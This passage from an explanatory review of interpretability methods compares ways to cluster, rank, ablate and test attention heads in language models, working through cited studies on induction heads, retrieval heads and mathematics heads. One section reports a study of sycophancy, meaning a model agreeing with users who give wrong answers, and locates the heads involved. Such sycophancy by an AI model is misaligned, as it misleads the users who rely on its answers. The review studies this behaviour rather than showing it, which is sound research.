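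Clusters fitted to the first training run mostly carried over to three more runs with different random seeds, but in one run a previous-token head was in the current-token cluster, and in another the current-token head was not separate from the others. The shape-based distance transferred best to new runs and came closest to what the researchers saw by eye, but it was worse at dividing the multigram heads. Wang and colleagues recommend a majority vote among the methods, with extra weight for the shape-based distance.

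The choice of text also changed which heads looked alike. The two induction heads had almost the same coefficient on general text at the end of training, but one had a clearly higher value on code. Ablation supported this difference, because removing that head did more damage to repeated patterns with punctuation and special characters.

### Components of susceptibility

Baker, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Structural Inference*, studied the same small model with a different measure. The susceptibility of a head to a kind of text describes how the head's response to small weight changes would shift if the training data contained slightly more of that text. The researchers don't have to retrain the model, because they can estimate this from random changes to the weights. In simplified form, for a single token,

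χ = −Cov(L(w) − L(w*), ℓ(w) − L(w)),

where w* is the trained set of weights, w is a slightly changed version of the head, L is the average loss on the training text, ℓ is the loss on the token, and Cov is the covariance. After standardisation, a negative value means that changes which make the model worse overall also make this token harder to predict, so the head normally helps to predict it. A positive value means that the head normally suppresses the token. These signs are the reverse of those in an effect table.

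Baker and colleagues built a table with one row per token and one column per head, and applied PCA to each layer. The first component was common to all heads and, because the columns were heads, it ranked tokens rather than heads. It accounted for 95% of the variation in the first layer and 99% in the second. Word endings tended to be at one end of this ranking, and word beginnings and spaces at the other.

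One nearly uniform component accounts for 99% of the variation, so the average correlation between two heads in the second layer must be about 0.99. Clustering the heads by raw correlation would therefore barely separate them. Their differences become visible only after the common component is removed.

The remaining components depended on how the researchers built the table. They also made a version with whole datasets instead of tokens, measured at many points in training.

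| Component | Single tokens, end of training | Whole datasets, throughout training |
|---|---|---|
| First | Common to all heads | Common to all heads (86% of the variation) |
| Second | Induction heads and the heads that support them, against the rest | Mainly the second layer's multigram heads (11%) |
| Third | Partly related to closing brackets | The induction heads, among others (1.6%) |

Both versions separate multigram heads from induction heads, but the components are less tidy than these short descriptions suggest. In the whole-dataset version, the second component also loaded strongly, with the opposite sign, on a previous-token head, and the third loaded strongly on four heads in the first layer.

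In the single-token version, the component for induction accounted for only 0.4% of the variation in the second layer. Its loadings changed little across ten new samples of tokens, and the same contrast appeared in all four training runs, so it was not just noise.

Wang, Baker and colleagues (2025), in *Embryology of a Language Model*, reanalysed these four runs with the heads from both layers in one table. The second component again had a similar pattern in every run. Its loadings were mostly positive in the first layer and negative in the second, so it partly separated the layers. The heads that support induction had the most positive loadings in the first layer, and the induction heads had the least negative ones in the second. This supports the claim that the induction component recurs, but it does not establish that the whole-dataset components recur in the same order, because Baker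 and colleagues ran that analysis on only one seed.

Heads with the same number did not have the same function from run to run. With heads numbered from zero, the induction heads were 6 and 7 in one run, 0 in another, and 1 and 3 in a third. Researchers comparing training runs therefore have to match heads by function rather than by number.

The same paper used UMAP to plot 260,000 tokens, each described by its susceptibilities for the 16 heads. Each point is a token in its context, not a head. The researchers varied the number of neighbours that UMAP considers from 15 to the equivalent of 8,000, and kept only the features that appeared every time. One of these was a group of spaces that follow other spaces. This group was not separate in a plot of the first three principal components, so a standard PCA plot would have missed it. The group appeared in all four runs, although it did not develop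 in the same way in each.

These components may not match groups based on an effect table. Baker and colleagues found almost no correlation between a token's susceptibility and the change in its loss after zero ablation, for the heads and datasets they compared.

### Testing whether the groups are real

K-means with four clusters returns four clusters even from random numbers, and stable clusters can still be artefacts of the method. Suppose 384 heads are spread evenly along a line from specialists in A to specialists in B. K-means with two clusters would cut the line near the middle every time, and only heads near the cut would change groups. By a rough calculation, about 95% of heads would keep the same label through ten refits on random halves. That is about as stable as the grouping in the BERT study, even though the heads in this example have no boundary between groups.

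To test whether the groups are robust to measurement error, a researcher can measure every effect again on new prompts, repeat the clustering, and compare the two groupings. The new prompts should include new templates. A common score for the comparison is the adjusted Rand index, which counts the pairs of heads that both groupings treat in the same way (together or apart) and corrects for chance. It is 1 for identical groupings and about 0 for unrelated ones.

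Held-out tasks test whether the groups predict heads' effects on tasks that weren't used to form them. With six tasks, the researcher can cluster the heads by their effects on five, then check whether heads in the same group have more similar effects on the sixth than heads in random groups of the same sizes. Groups that differ only in overall strength could pass this test, because heads with strong effects on the first five tasks often have strong effects on the sixth too. Repeating the test with random groups of similarly strong heads would reveal this.

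Shuffling shows what clusters look like when a head's effect on one task is unrelated to its effects on the others. The researcher shuffles each column separately, which keeps all the effects on each task but assigns them to random heads, then clusters the shuffled table, and repeats both steps many times. If the clusters in the real table are no more distinct than those in the shuffled ones, they are not evidence of typical profiles. Shuffling only within layers tests whether the groups reflect more than a division by layer.

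To compare results from real and shuffled tables, or from different numbers of clusters, researchers often use the silhouette score. For each head it is

s = (b − a) / max(a, b),

where a is the average distance to other heads in the same cluster and b is the average distance to heads in the nearest other cluster. Values near 1 mean well-separated clusters, and values near 0 mean that the head is on a border. The score is less useful with very few heads. In the learning-coefficient study, Wang and colleagues found that this and two similar scores did not work well with eight curves per layer, so they chose the number of clusters by eye.

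It is therefore useful to report results for several values of k, the number of clusters, instead of only the best-looking one. Heads that stay together across many values of k are better candidates for a real group than heads that are together only when k is four. If the boundaries move with every change in k, the heads probably vary gradually, and their positions on a continuous plot describe them better than group names.

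## Cut-offs, rankings and overlap counts

Many researchers list the heads that matter most for each task, without clustering them, and count how many appear on more than one list. They treat a head as specialised if it appears on one list and shared if it appears on several. This requires choosing a cut-off, because effects vary continuously and there is often no obvious point at which a head starts to matter.

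### Four ways to choose a cut-off

The simplest rule is a fixed cut-off. The table gives the Jaccard overlap between tasks A and B for the six invented heads at three cut-offs. This overlap is the number of heads on both tasks' lists divided by the number on at least one.

| Effect of at least | Heads for A | Heads for B | Jaccard overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | h1 | h2 | 0 |
| 0.05 | h1, h3, h6 | h2, h3 | 1/4 = 0.25 |
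| 0.03 | h1, h2, h3, h4, h6 | h2, h3, h4 | 3/5 = 0.6 |

With a cut-off of 0.5, the two tasks share no heads, and the universal head h3 gets no label because its largest effect is 0.40. With a cut-off of 0.03, most of the heads look shared, including h2, the clearest specialist in B. Its effect on A is exactly 0.03, so requiring an effect above 0.03 would remove it from A's list and lower the overlap to 0.4. The standard error is 0.02, which is too large for the data to support that distinction.

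The opposing head h5 is on neither list because its effects are negative. If the rule ignored the sign of the effect, h5 would join both lists, and the overlap at 0.05 would rise from 0.25 to 0.4. Some scores have no sign, so they always mix opposing heads with helpful ones.

A second rule takes the top k heads for each task. The lists are then equally long, which makes them easier to compare, but each list has k heads even if only one matters. In the example, the top two heads for task C are h3, with an effect of 0.35, and h4, with 0.03.

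Taking a top percentage of heads adjusts the list's length to the size of the model. The top 2% is about 20 heads in a model with 1,024 but one in a model with 48. Researchers also have to choose between ranking heads across the whole model and ranking them within each layer, which forces every layer to contribute equally. In *CASS*, a method for merging fine-tuned models, Li, Cao and colleagues (2026) rank heads across all layers because each layer has relatively few. They consider the size of a head's contribution a poor guide to which task it serves, because many heads are active on every task, so they score each head by how far its contribution deviates from the head's average. This kind of score favours specialised heads by design, so low overlap between the resulting lists would not be surprising.

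The fourth rule looks for an elbow, the point where a curve bends. When the invented heads are sorted by their effect on A, the effect drops from 0.40 to 0.06 after the second head, so a cut there is easy to defend. Real rankings often decline smoothly. Bansal, Gopalakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking the Role of Scale for In-Context Learning*, looked for an elbow in accuracy instead. They studied OPT-66B, an open model with 66 billion parameters and 4,608 heads, on 14 tasks. For each task, they removed heads in steps of 10%, starting with the least important. Average accuracy barely changed until about 70% of the heads were gone, which would leave roughly 1,400 important ones. But each step removed about 460 heads, so this count is imprecise, and results varied by task. On two tasks, accuracy without examples in the prompt was higher after 70% of the heads were removed than before.

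A loss budget is a more explicit version of this rule. Sheng and Fu (2026), in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, rank the components of a model and keep the smallest number k that satisfies

loss with only the top k components ≤ τ,

where τ is a limit chosen in advance. The limit is still a choice. Sheng and Fu compared the sizes of the resulting circuits under three training schemes, and the order of the three changed when τ rose from 0.04 to 0.08.

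### How many heads two lists share by chance

Two lists can overlap even if the tasks have nothing to do with each other. Suppose a model has N heads and each list contains K of them, chosen at random. Any head on the first list has a probability of K/N of being on the second, and there are K such heads, so

expected number of shared heads = K × K/N = K²/N.

In a model with 1,024 heads, two random top-20 lists share 0.39 heads on average, and two random top-205 lists (the top 20%) share about 41. Jaccard overlap also grows with the length of the lists. If two random lists each contain a fraction p of the heads, their expected Jaccard overlap is roughly p/(2 − p), which is 0.01 for the top 2%, 0.11 for the top 20% and 0.33 for the top half.

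The hypergeometric distribution gives the probability of each possible count:

P(m shared heads) = C(K, m) × C(N − K, K − m) / C(N, K),

where C(n, r) is the number of ways to choose r items from n. Two random top-20 lists from 1,024 heads share no heads 67% of the time, one head 27% of the time, and three or more only 0.6% of the time. Three shared heads out of 20 are therefore good evidence of a connection between two tasks, although most of the heads on the lists differ.

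A high overlap can also be barely above chance. Sheng and Fu extracted circuits repeatedly from the same model and compared the top ten groups of connections, finding a Jaccard overlap of 0.78 to 0.80. But in a version of the model with most of its weights set to zero, random lists of the same size had an overlap of 0.75 to 0.77. Chance overlap is this high when a top-ten list is drawn from only about a dozen candidates.

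### Baselines in a study of sycophancy

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with a user who is wrong. Pandey (2026), in *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway*, tested whether the same heads are involved in sycophancy and in judging whether a statement is true. In the sycophancy task, the user answers a trivia question and asks the model to confirm the answer. In the other task, the model says whether a statement is true or false. Each head's score is the size of the difference between its average output on prompts with a wrong answer and its average output on prompts with a right one.

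Pandey sets K to the square root of N, rounded up. K²/N is then about 1, so random lists share about one head whatever the size of the model. Across twelve models, the real lists had between 40% and 87% of their heads in common. Four of them show the range:

| Model | Heads | K | Shared | Share of the list | Times chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 208 | 15 | 13 | 87% | 12 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1,024 | 32 | 21 | 66% | 21 |
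| Phi-4 | 1,600 | 40 | 16 | 40% | 16 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 5,120 | 72 | 57 | 79% | 56 |

The last two columns rank the models differently. Gemma has the largest share but the smallest ratio, because a ratio to chance cannot exceed N/K, which is about 14 for Gemma and 71 for the 70-billion-parameter Llama. Pandey points out this problem and also reports the share.

The hypergeometric test assumes that every head is equally likely to be on a list, but important heads often cluster in certain layers. If two top-20 lists come from the same 128 heads, the overlap expected by chance is 20²/128, or about 3 heads instead of 0.39. A layer-matched baseline allows for this by shuffling heads only within their own layers, so each layer keeps the same number of important heads for each task. Pandey ran this shuffle 10,000 times in each of eight models, and the overlap remained significant in all of them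 (p < 0.0001). It also remained significant with other list lengths from 5 to 50 heads in the ten models tested.

Random lists are still a weak comparison, since some heads are active on almost any text. Pandey found that the overlap between heads for sycophancy and heads for unrelated tasks about sentiment and topic was four to seven times chance. For tasks that involve judging correctness, the overlap with sycophancy was 12 to 25 times chance. Overlap with unrelated tasks is therefore the better baseline for a claim that two particular tasks share heads. The sycophancy result also exceeds this baseline, but by a much smaller margin than it exceeds chance.

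The amount of overlap also depends on the score. Pandey ranked heads again by activation patching in three smaller models. The top 15 heads for the two tasks had 10 in common in Gemma-2-2B and 11 in Qwen2.5-1.5B, but only 3 in Llama-3.1-8B. (The paper reports the Llama result as 2.8 times chance, but using K²/N gives 13.7 times.) Three shared heads would be unlikely by chance, but they make up only a fifth of each list, whereas the first score gave an overlap of two-thirds in the same model.

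Even a head on both lists may be necessary for only one of the tasks. Removing the 13 shared heads from Gemma-2-2B raised the rate of sycophantic agreement from 28% to 81%, but accuracy at judging statements hardly changed (from 69% to 70%). Pandey concludes that these heads help the model resist pressure from the user but aren't necessary for judging facts. The heads would therefore look specialised in an effect table with these two tasks.

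### Tied scores

If several heads tie at the cut-off, a tie-breaking rule has to determine which ones are listed. Software often takes them in numerical order. Suppose the same 100 heads tie for first place on two tasks, and each list has room for ten. Taking them in numerical order puts the same ten heads on both lists, so the Jaccard overlap is 1. If ten are chosen at random for each task, the lists share one head on average, and the overlap is about 0.05.

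Sheng and Fu found a case almost as extreme when they compared two versions of a small transformer that predicts the next step of a formal proof, one with ordinary weights and one with 75% of its weights fixed at zero. They scored each head by its number of connections in the extracted circuit, and many heads tied. With ties broken by head number, the two versions' top ten heads had a Jaccard overlap of 0.666 on proofs that both versions got right and 0.554 on near misses. With ties broken at random, the overlap fell to 0.028 and 0.027. The circuits and scores had not changed, so nearly all of the apparent similarity came from the numbering of the heads.

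They then tried scoring by the influence of individual weights, which produced no ties at the cut-off. The overlap was 0.00585, compared with 0.00534 for random lists. The comparison was between two models on the same tasks, but effect tables are also prone to ties. Accuracy on 200 prompts can change only in steps of 0.005, so hundreds of heads may have identical effects, especially at zero. Breaking ties at random many times and averaging the results avoids the problem, as does using score differences instead of accuracy.

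### Lists of different lengths

When one list is much longer than the other, Jaccard overlap is low even if the longer list contains every head on the shorter one. Lin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval Heads are Dynamic*, studied heads that copy information from a long document. The model had to find a random string hidden in the text and repeat it. For each token the model generated, they counted a head as active if the token it attended to most was in the hidden string and matched the generated token. They compared the active heads at each step with a fixed list of the k heads most active on average.

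In Llama-3.1-8B, about 13 heads were active at a typical step. Their Jaccard overlap with the fixed list fell as the list got longer. Lin and colleagues concluded that even a long fixed list misses most of the active heads. The table adds two columns calculated from their averages. One is the highest overlap possible with 13 active heads, and the other is the smallest share of active heads that could be on the fixed list, given the measured overlap.

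| Length of fixed list (k) | Measured overlap | Highest possible | Active heads on the list |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.35 | 0.65 | at least 54% |
| 50 | 0.21 | 0.26 | at least 81% |
| 100 | 0.12 | 0.13 | at least 95% |

The fall in overlap therefore supports the opposite conclusion. If both averages cover the same steps, the 100 most active heads include nearly all the heads active at a typical step. In the other four models, they include at least 89%. Lin and colleagues' main finding doesn't depend on this comparison. The active heads did change from step to step, with an average overlap of only 0.28 between neighbouring steps in this model, and 238 heads were active at least once. But most of the variation was within a pool of about 100 heads. When lists differ in length, the share of the shorter list that appears on the longer one is easier to interpret than Jaccard overlap.

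### Comparing complete rankings

Rank correlation avoids a cut-off by comparing the order of all the heads. Spearman's version is

ρ = 1 − 6 Σ d² / (N(N² − 1)),

where d is the difference between a head's ranks on the two tasks, assuming no ties. It is 1 for identical rankings, about 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for opposite ones. For the invented heads on tasks A and B, the squared differences add up to 30, so ρ = 1 − 180/210, or 0.14. Most of the disagreement comes from the specialists h1 and h2.

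Bansal and colleagues used this measure on OPT-66B in 2022. Removing each of the 4,608 heads separately would have taken too much compute, so they estimated how sensitive the loss was to each head's output, ignoring the sign. The head rankings were positively correlated for every pair of the 14 tasks. They took this as evidence that the tasks share a set of important heads.

Two tasks' rankings could correlate weakly even when their most important heads were largely the same. The ranking for ReCoRD, a reading-comprehension task, had a correlation of only 0.13 with the rankings for COPA and Winogrande, two tests of common-sense reasoning. Yet the top 30% of heads for ReCoRD included 71% of those for COPA and 76% of those for Winogrande, compared with 30% expected by chance. This is partly because rank correlation gives as much weight to the order of the thousands of unimportant heads as to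 the order of the important ones. But if the order within the top 30% and within the rest were random, an overlap of 71% would still give a correlation of about 0.37, so the rankings must have partly reversed each other within those groups.

To test what the differences meant in practice, Bansal and colleagues removed heads in the order of ReCoRD's ranking and measured accuracy on COPA and Winogrande. Accuracy hardly changed until half the heads were gone, but it had dropped sharply by the time 70% were gone. Some heads that were unnecessary for ReCoRD therefore mattered for the other tasks.

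Rankings for two tasks can also correlate highly while sharing few top heads, and the two measures can give different answers about which tasks are more alike. Pandey also ranked heads on prompts that instruct the model to lie. In Phi-4, the sycophancy rankings correlated more strongly with these rankings (0.89) than with those for judging statements (0.80), but shared fewer of the top 40 heads with them (10, compared with 16). A score that depends on the size of a head's output may also produce high correlations between almost any two tasks, because some heads write larger vectors than others whatever the text.

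A third option is to take the top heads for one task and average their percentiles in the other task's ranking. Random heads would average about the 50th percentile. This method needs only one cut-off, and it takes account of near misses, which an overlap count leaves out.

### Induction heads and function-vector heads

The clearest example of near misses comes from research on in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up a task from examples in the prompt. Given "hot → cold, tall → short, fast →", for instance, a model can infer that the task is to give the opposite. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, by Yin and Steinhardt, compares two kinds of head that might be responsible, induction heads and the function-vector heads that carry a compact encoding of the task.

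Yin and Steinhardt gave every head in 12 models two scores. The models were from the Pythia, GPT-2 and Llama 2 families and had between 70 million and 7 billion parameters. The induction score is the attention-based one described earlier. The function-vector score takes three steps:

1. Run the model on prompts that each contain ten correct examples of a task, and average the head's output over them. Call this average ā.
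2. Shuffle the answers in the examples, so that they no longer demonstrate the task.
3. Run the model on the shuffled prompts, replace the head's output with ā, and measure how much this helps.

In symbols,

function-vector score = f(y | shuffled prompt, head output = ā) − f(y | shuffled prompt),

where f is the model's output for the correct answer y. A high score means that the head's average output restores some of the information about the task that the shuffling removed. The researchers averaged the scores over 37 tasks, with 100 prompts for each.

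The researchers classed the top 2% of heads on each score as induction heads and function-vector heads. The two lists had no heads in common in seven of the 12 models and overlapped by 5% to 15% in the other five. The researchers concluded that the two types are mostly distinct. But heads of each type were typically at about the 90th to 95th percentile on the other type's score. In a model with 1,024 heads, those percentiles are ranks of about 50 to 100, so many of these heads narrowly missed a list of 20. With a cut-off of 10%, far more of them would probably have counted as both.

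The seven zeros are weaker evidence of separation than they seem. Four of the models have 144 heads or fewer, so their lists contain three heads at most. One shared head would be an overlap of at least 33%, but no model exceeded 15%, so all four must be among the seven. In the largest models, two random lists of 20 heads would share none about two-thirds of the time. The percentiles are more informative because they show that the scores are related even where the lists don't overlap.

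#### Ablation with exclusion

Overlap between the lists of induction heads and function-vector heads makes ordinary ablation hard to interpret. When Yin and Steinhardt removed the heads with the highest induction scores, accuracy on tasks learned from examples fell more than when they removed random heads. Removing function-vector heads reduced accuracy further, but the difference shrank as they removed more heads. Longer lists have more heads in common, so they were increasingly removing the same heads in both conditions.

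They therefore repeated the experiment. To remove n induction heads, they chose the n heads with the highest induction scores, skipping any in the top 2% for function vectors, and they did the reverse for function-vector heads. In models with more than a billion parameters, removing induction heads now lowered accuracy about as little as removing random heads. Removing function-vector heads still lowered accuracy considerably, and the gap between the two effects widened with model size. In the smallest model, the two types mattered about equally.

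This is strong evidence that function-vector heads matter for reasons other than induction. The evidence against induction heads is narrower. It shows that the model can do without induction heads that aren't also strong function-vector heads, but not what heads with high scores on both contribute by induction. The exclusion also protects only the top 2% of heads, although the researchers removed up to 20%, so a head just below the cut-off could be on both lists.

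#### Two measures of in-context learning

The result seemed to contradict the earlier view that induction heads are the main source of in-context learning, which had reasonable support. Besides their ablations in small models, Olsson and colleagues had found that induction heads appear in training at the same time as the model gets better at using earlier text. Bansal and colleagues found an overlap in OPT-66B between the heads that are good at finding earlier occurrences of a token and the heads that matter for ordinary tasks. They concluded that induction heads can support more sophisticated behaviour than copying, but that other heads can too.

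Much of the disagreement comes from the measure. Olsson and colleagues measured in-context learning by how much better a model predicts late tokens than early ones in ordinary text. Yin and Steinhardt call this the token-loss difference and calculate it as

loss on the 50th token − loss on the 500th token.

The token-loss difference was measured on 10,000 texts, with the same exclusion rule. In models with more than 345 million parameters, removing induction heads changed this difference more than removing function-vector heads did, which is the opposite of the result for accuracy. The gap narrowed as models got larger.

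The two measures depend on different abilities. In Yin and Steinhardt's tasks, the correct answer does not appear in the prompt, so copying alone can't produce it. But the 500th token of an ordinary text may be part of a name or phrase that has already appeared, and an induction head can help to predict it. The earlier view therefore holds up fairly well on the measure Olsson and colleagues used, but that measure doesn't support the further claim that induction heads explain how models learn new tasks from a few examples.

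The scores also change during training. Yin and Steinhardt followed seven Pythia models and found that induction heads appeared after about 1,000 of 143,000 training steps, while function-vector heads appeared after about 16,000. Many heads that ended up with high function-vector scores had high induction scores earlier, but no heads changed in the other direction. Yin and Steinhardt suggest that induction may be a step towards the more complex function. If so, a head's label could depend on when in training someone measured it.

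#### Copying labels and choosing between them

Yang, Cho and Inoue (2025), in *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning*, reached a more favourable conclusion about induction heads. They divided in-context learning into recognising the possible answers, such as "positive" and "negative", and choosing the right one. The recognition score measures how much of a head's output points towards the possible answers as a group. The score for choosing measures how much the output favours the right answer over the wrong ones, relative to the recognition score.

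On seven classification datasets, induction heads overlapped much more with recognition heads than with choosing heads. In Llama3-8B, the top 10% of induction heads ranked on average near the top 20% for recognition but only near the top 50% for choosing, which is no better than chance. Removing the top 3% of induction heads greatly reduced accuracy, mainly because the model stopped giving any of the possible answers. Recognition heads were also fairly consistent across datasets, while choosing heads varied widely, so recognition heads seem to be shared across these tasks and choosing heads more specialised.

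This is compatible with the result from ablation with exclusion. In classification, the possible answers appear in the examples, so a head that copies them is useful. Yang and colleagues also removed the top induction heads, including those that rank highly for recognition, and they cite that overlap as a reason for the damage. Yin and Steinhardt also found that induction heads mattered when they did not exclude heads that scored highly on both measures.

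Yang and colleagues say the earlier study found a strong overlap between induction heads and function-vector heads. This description fits the study's percentiles but not its lists of the two kinds of head, which had no heads in common in most of the models.

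## Testing whether a head is specialised or shared

Plots and overlap counts suggest which heads are specialised and which are shared. To test these labels, a researcher can remove all the heads chosen for one task, measure the model's performance on every task, and repeat this for each task. The results form a source-by-target table, where each row shows how the model performs on every target task without the heads chosen for one source task.

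If every task depends on its own heads, the damage is concentrated on the diagonal, where source and target are the same. If the tasks share their heads, the rows look alike. A column of high values means that the target task is easily damaged, whichever heads are removed. A row of high values means that the heads chosen for the source task matter for every task, or that the researcher removed more heads than in the other rows. A low value doesn't prove that the heads can't help with the target task, since Merullo and colleagues got inhibition heads to work on the colour task by redirecting their attention.

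### Double dissociation

If removing the heads for task A ruins performance on A but leaves performance on task B intact, the result is a single dissociation. This is weak evidence of specialisation, because B may be easy enough that the model could still do it after losing almost any heads. A double dissociation also requires that removing B's heads harms performance on B more than removing A's heads does.

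Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Interpreting and Exploiting Functional Specialization in Multi-Head Attention under Multi-task Learning*, borrowed this criterion from neuroscience and turned it into a score,

D_A = R_A(B's heads removed) − R_A(A's heads removed),

where R_A is performance on A as a percentage of the intact model's. If the model keeps 85% of its performance on A without B's heads and 60% without A's own heads, D_A is 25 points. D_B is the same with the tasks swapped. Both scores must be positive for a double dissociation, and the researchers call the specialisation distinct if the average is at least 10 points. Each score compares two values in the same column, so a task can't score highly only because it is fragile. If one set of heads is more damaging to both tasks, one of the two scores will be negative.

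The study covered seven models, including three sizes of BERT. The researchers fine-tuned each model on two or five tasks at once. They estimated each head's importance from how sensitive the loss was to scaling the head's output, then removed the 30% of heads most important to each task. All ten pairs of tasks showed a double dissociation, but in the base version of BERT the average score reached 10 points for only four pairs.

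The table gives the fall in performance, in percentage points, for the base version of BERT after training on all five tasks. The first three tasks compare two pieces of text, and the last two classify one.

| Heads removed | Inference | Paraphrase | Question answering | Topic | Sentiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inference | 25.7 | 16.1 | 28.9 | 2.5 | 6.7 |
| Paraphrase | 21.4 | 18.2 | 29.5 | 3.0 | 6.9 |
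| Question answering | 24.6 | 16.7 | 32.8 | 2.6 | 5.7 |
| Topic | 18.0 | 11.4 | 20.9 | 14.5 | 7.0 |
| Sentiment | 14.4 | 10.2 | 16.3 | 8.0 | 9.6 |
| Random | 3.2 | 2.2 | 5.2 | 0.9 | 0.8 |

The largest value in each column is on the diagonal, so each task is harmed most by removing its own heads. But removing the topic heads harms question answering (20.9) more than topic classification (14.5). In an analysis of variance on the 25 values above the random row, the target task accounts for about 77% of the variation and the source task for 4%. Only the remaining 19% depends on the combination of source and target, which is where specialisation would appear. The average dissociation score over the five tasks is about 7 points, below the researchers' criterion for a distinct effect.

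The separation also came mostly from the extra training. When Li and colleagues trained only the output layers and left the rest of BERT unchanged, the average score over the ten pairs was 6.3 points lower. Their result therefore doesn't directly apply to general-purpose language models, which haven't been trained this way on a few separate tasks.

More similar tasks had lower dissociation scores. To check whether this was only a matter of format, the researchers rewrote the topic task so that the model had to decide whether two texts had the same topic. The average score for this task and question answering hardly changed, from 10.1 to 10.6, so in this case the format had little effect on how specialised the heads looked. But the new version was far more fragile. Without the question-answering heads, its accuracy was 65%, compared with 92% for the original topic task.

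### Control heads, control prompts and new datasets

Removing 43 of BERT's 144 heads would probably do some damage whichever heads they were, which is why the table has a random row. Because the chosen heads may cluster in a few sensitive layers, a stricter, layer-matched control removes the same number of heads from each layer as the chosen set. *A Broader Look into MLLM's Retrieval Heads* (2026) uses such a control for retrieval heads, which fetch information from the prompt, and defines the effect of a set S as

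E(S) = average score without matched random heads − score without S.

The average is over three random draws of non-retrieval heads, and none of the test examples were used to choose the heads.

A large E(S) could mean that the model has stopped producing sensible text. *Can Retrieval Heads See Images?* (2026) reports that masking 58 image-retrieval heads in Qwen3-VL-8B cut accuracy at finding images to 0%, while layer-matched random masking left it much higher. In a separate test on documents, the researchers recorded how often masking made the output repetitive, which helps to detect this failure.

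Another useful control is a set of heads that contribute strongly to the answer, but not by the route under study. *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* ranks heads by how much they promote the answer when they read the relevant passage. The lowest-ranked heads promote it mainly from other parts of the text. In Qwen3-8B, removing the top 50 heads reduced a score for overlap with the correct answer from 0.40 to zero, while removing the lowest-ranked heads changed little. Removing the top heads also left arithmetic and the recall of learned facts at their baselines. This is a single dissociation, because the researchers did not remove arithmetic heads and test retrieval.

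The control prompts should differ from the main task in as few ways as possible. In *Where Do LLMs Retrieve Network Information?* (2026), the model has to copy a domain name or IP address from a record in the prompt. One control keeps the record but asks for its category, another keeps it but asks what "IP" stands for, and a third replaces the whole prompt with a sum. A head specialised for this retrieval should not matter for any of the controls, but it should still matter when the researchers reword the original question.

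Testing heads on a second dataset that requires the same ability shows whether they support that ability more generally or matter only for the first dataset. Yang and colleagues chose the top 3% of recognition heads on one sentiment dataset and removed them on six other classification datasets. In three Llama models, accuracy fell almost to zero on three of the six datasets and fell less on two others. In Yi-34B, accuracy fell most on a different group of datasets. The heads were therefore useful beyond the dataset used to identify them, but the extent varied by model.

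### Finding important heads from random groups

Bair and colleagues combined removal tests like these with a faster way to find the heads. Llama-3.1-8B has 1,024 heads. A thorough search removes each head in turn, keeps the most damaging removal, and repeats the process until it has five heads, which takes 5,120 evaluations of the model. Their method, based on a technique called compressed sensing, needed only 100 for school mathematics problems. It has three steps:

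1. Form random groups of heads, with each head in about the same number of groups.
2. Zero the outputs of one group at a time and measure the model's accuracy on 100 problems.
3. Fit a regression that predicts accuracy from which heads were missing, and select the five heads with the most negative coefficients.

The regression model is

y = β₀ + Φx + ε,

where y lists the measured accuracies and β₀ is the baseline. Φ is a grid with a 1 for each missing head and a 0 for each active one, x contains the unknown effects of removing single heads, and ε is noise. With 100 measurements and 1,024 unknowns, ordinary regression has no unique solution. Bair and colleagues use Lasso, which chooses x to minimise

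(1/2M) ‖y − β₀ − Φx‖² + λ Σ|x_j|,

where M is the number of measurements. The second term penalises nonzero effects, so most estimates end up at exactly zero.

This search assumes sparsity and additivity. Sparsity means that only a few heads matter much for the task. If k of N heads matter, the number of measurements needed grows roughly with k log(N/k) instead of N. Additivity means that the effect of removing several heads together is about the sum of the effects of removing each one alone. Self-repair violates additivity, so the search could miss two heads that back each other up.

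Bair and colleagues reply that they assume additivity only for the few most important heads and that the method works in practice. They compared it with ProxySPEX, which also estimates interactions between heads. Removing the five heads found by each method lowered accuracy on school mathematics similarly, by 41.1 points for theirs with 300 measurements and 41.9 for ProxySPEX with 500. However, they had limited computing power and ran ProxySPEX on only 96 heads in three layers, so this was not a full comparison.

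### Five heads for mathematics

The table shows how far Llama-3.1-8B's scores fall, in percentage points, after removing the top five heads for each source. GSM8K contains school mathematics word problems, and Arithmetic contains short sums. MBPP and HumanEval test code writing. The general score is an average over four tests of common sense, reading and knowledge. The swearing figure is instead the percentage fall in the number of swear words the model writes when asked for them.

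| Heads chosen on | Same dataset | Second dataset for the ability | General tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 40.6 | 60.2 (Arithmetic) | 1.0 |
| Arithmetic | 67.2 | 37.2 (GSM8K) | 0.2 |
| MBPP | 11.7 | 15.9 (HumanEval) | 0.7 |
| Swearing prompts | 80.0 | – | 0.5 |
| Rhyming prompts | 18.3 | – | 2.7 |

The evidence is strongest for mathematics. Removing heads chosen on word problems (GSM8K) lowered accuracy even more on short sums (Arithmetic) than on the word problems, although the two datasets look quite different. Two heads, L15H13 and L16H21, were chosen on both datasets, and removing only these two lowered accuracy on GSM8K by 35 points. Earlier researchers had found that L16H21 tends to attend to the first number in a sum and L15H13 to the second. Removing five random heads lowered accuracy on GSM8K by about 6 points and did not lower it on Arithmetic. The random heads were not matched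 by layer to the chosen ones, but the choice of layers alone is unlikely to explain such a large difference.

The transfer between datasets did not occur in every model. In Llama-3.2-1B, removing the GSM8K heads lowered accuracy on GSM8K from 33% to 10%, but lowered accuracy on Arithmetic only from 52% to 50%. The lists for the two datasets had no heads in common, so the GSM8K heads in this model may do something other than calculation, such as reading the problem or writing out the steps.

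The source-by-target table is also incomplete. The detailed results don't include the effect of the mathematics heads on code, or of the code heads on mathematics, so they can't show a double dissociation between the two. In all the general tests the model chooses between given answers, whereas in the code tests it has to write a program. The code heads could therefore be for writing longer or more structured text. This objection is weaker for mathematics, because Arithmetic is also scored by comparing given answers. The swearing result comes from only 12 prompts, six of which had also been used to choose the heads.

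The lower-ranked heads in each list are uncertain. Each GSM8K run removed about 2% of the heads, so each head was removed in only about two of the 100 runs. When Bair and colleagues compared their ranking with one made by removing heads one at a time, the rankings shared, on average, only half of their top two heads and a third of their top five. With 300 runs, these figures rose to 67% and 53%. Bair and colleagues attribute the low agreement to only two heads mattering much, which leaves the other three places in the top five to heads with small effects. This explains the mismatch in the top five but not in the top two.

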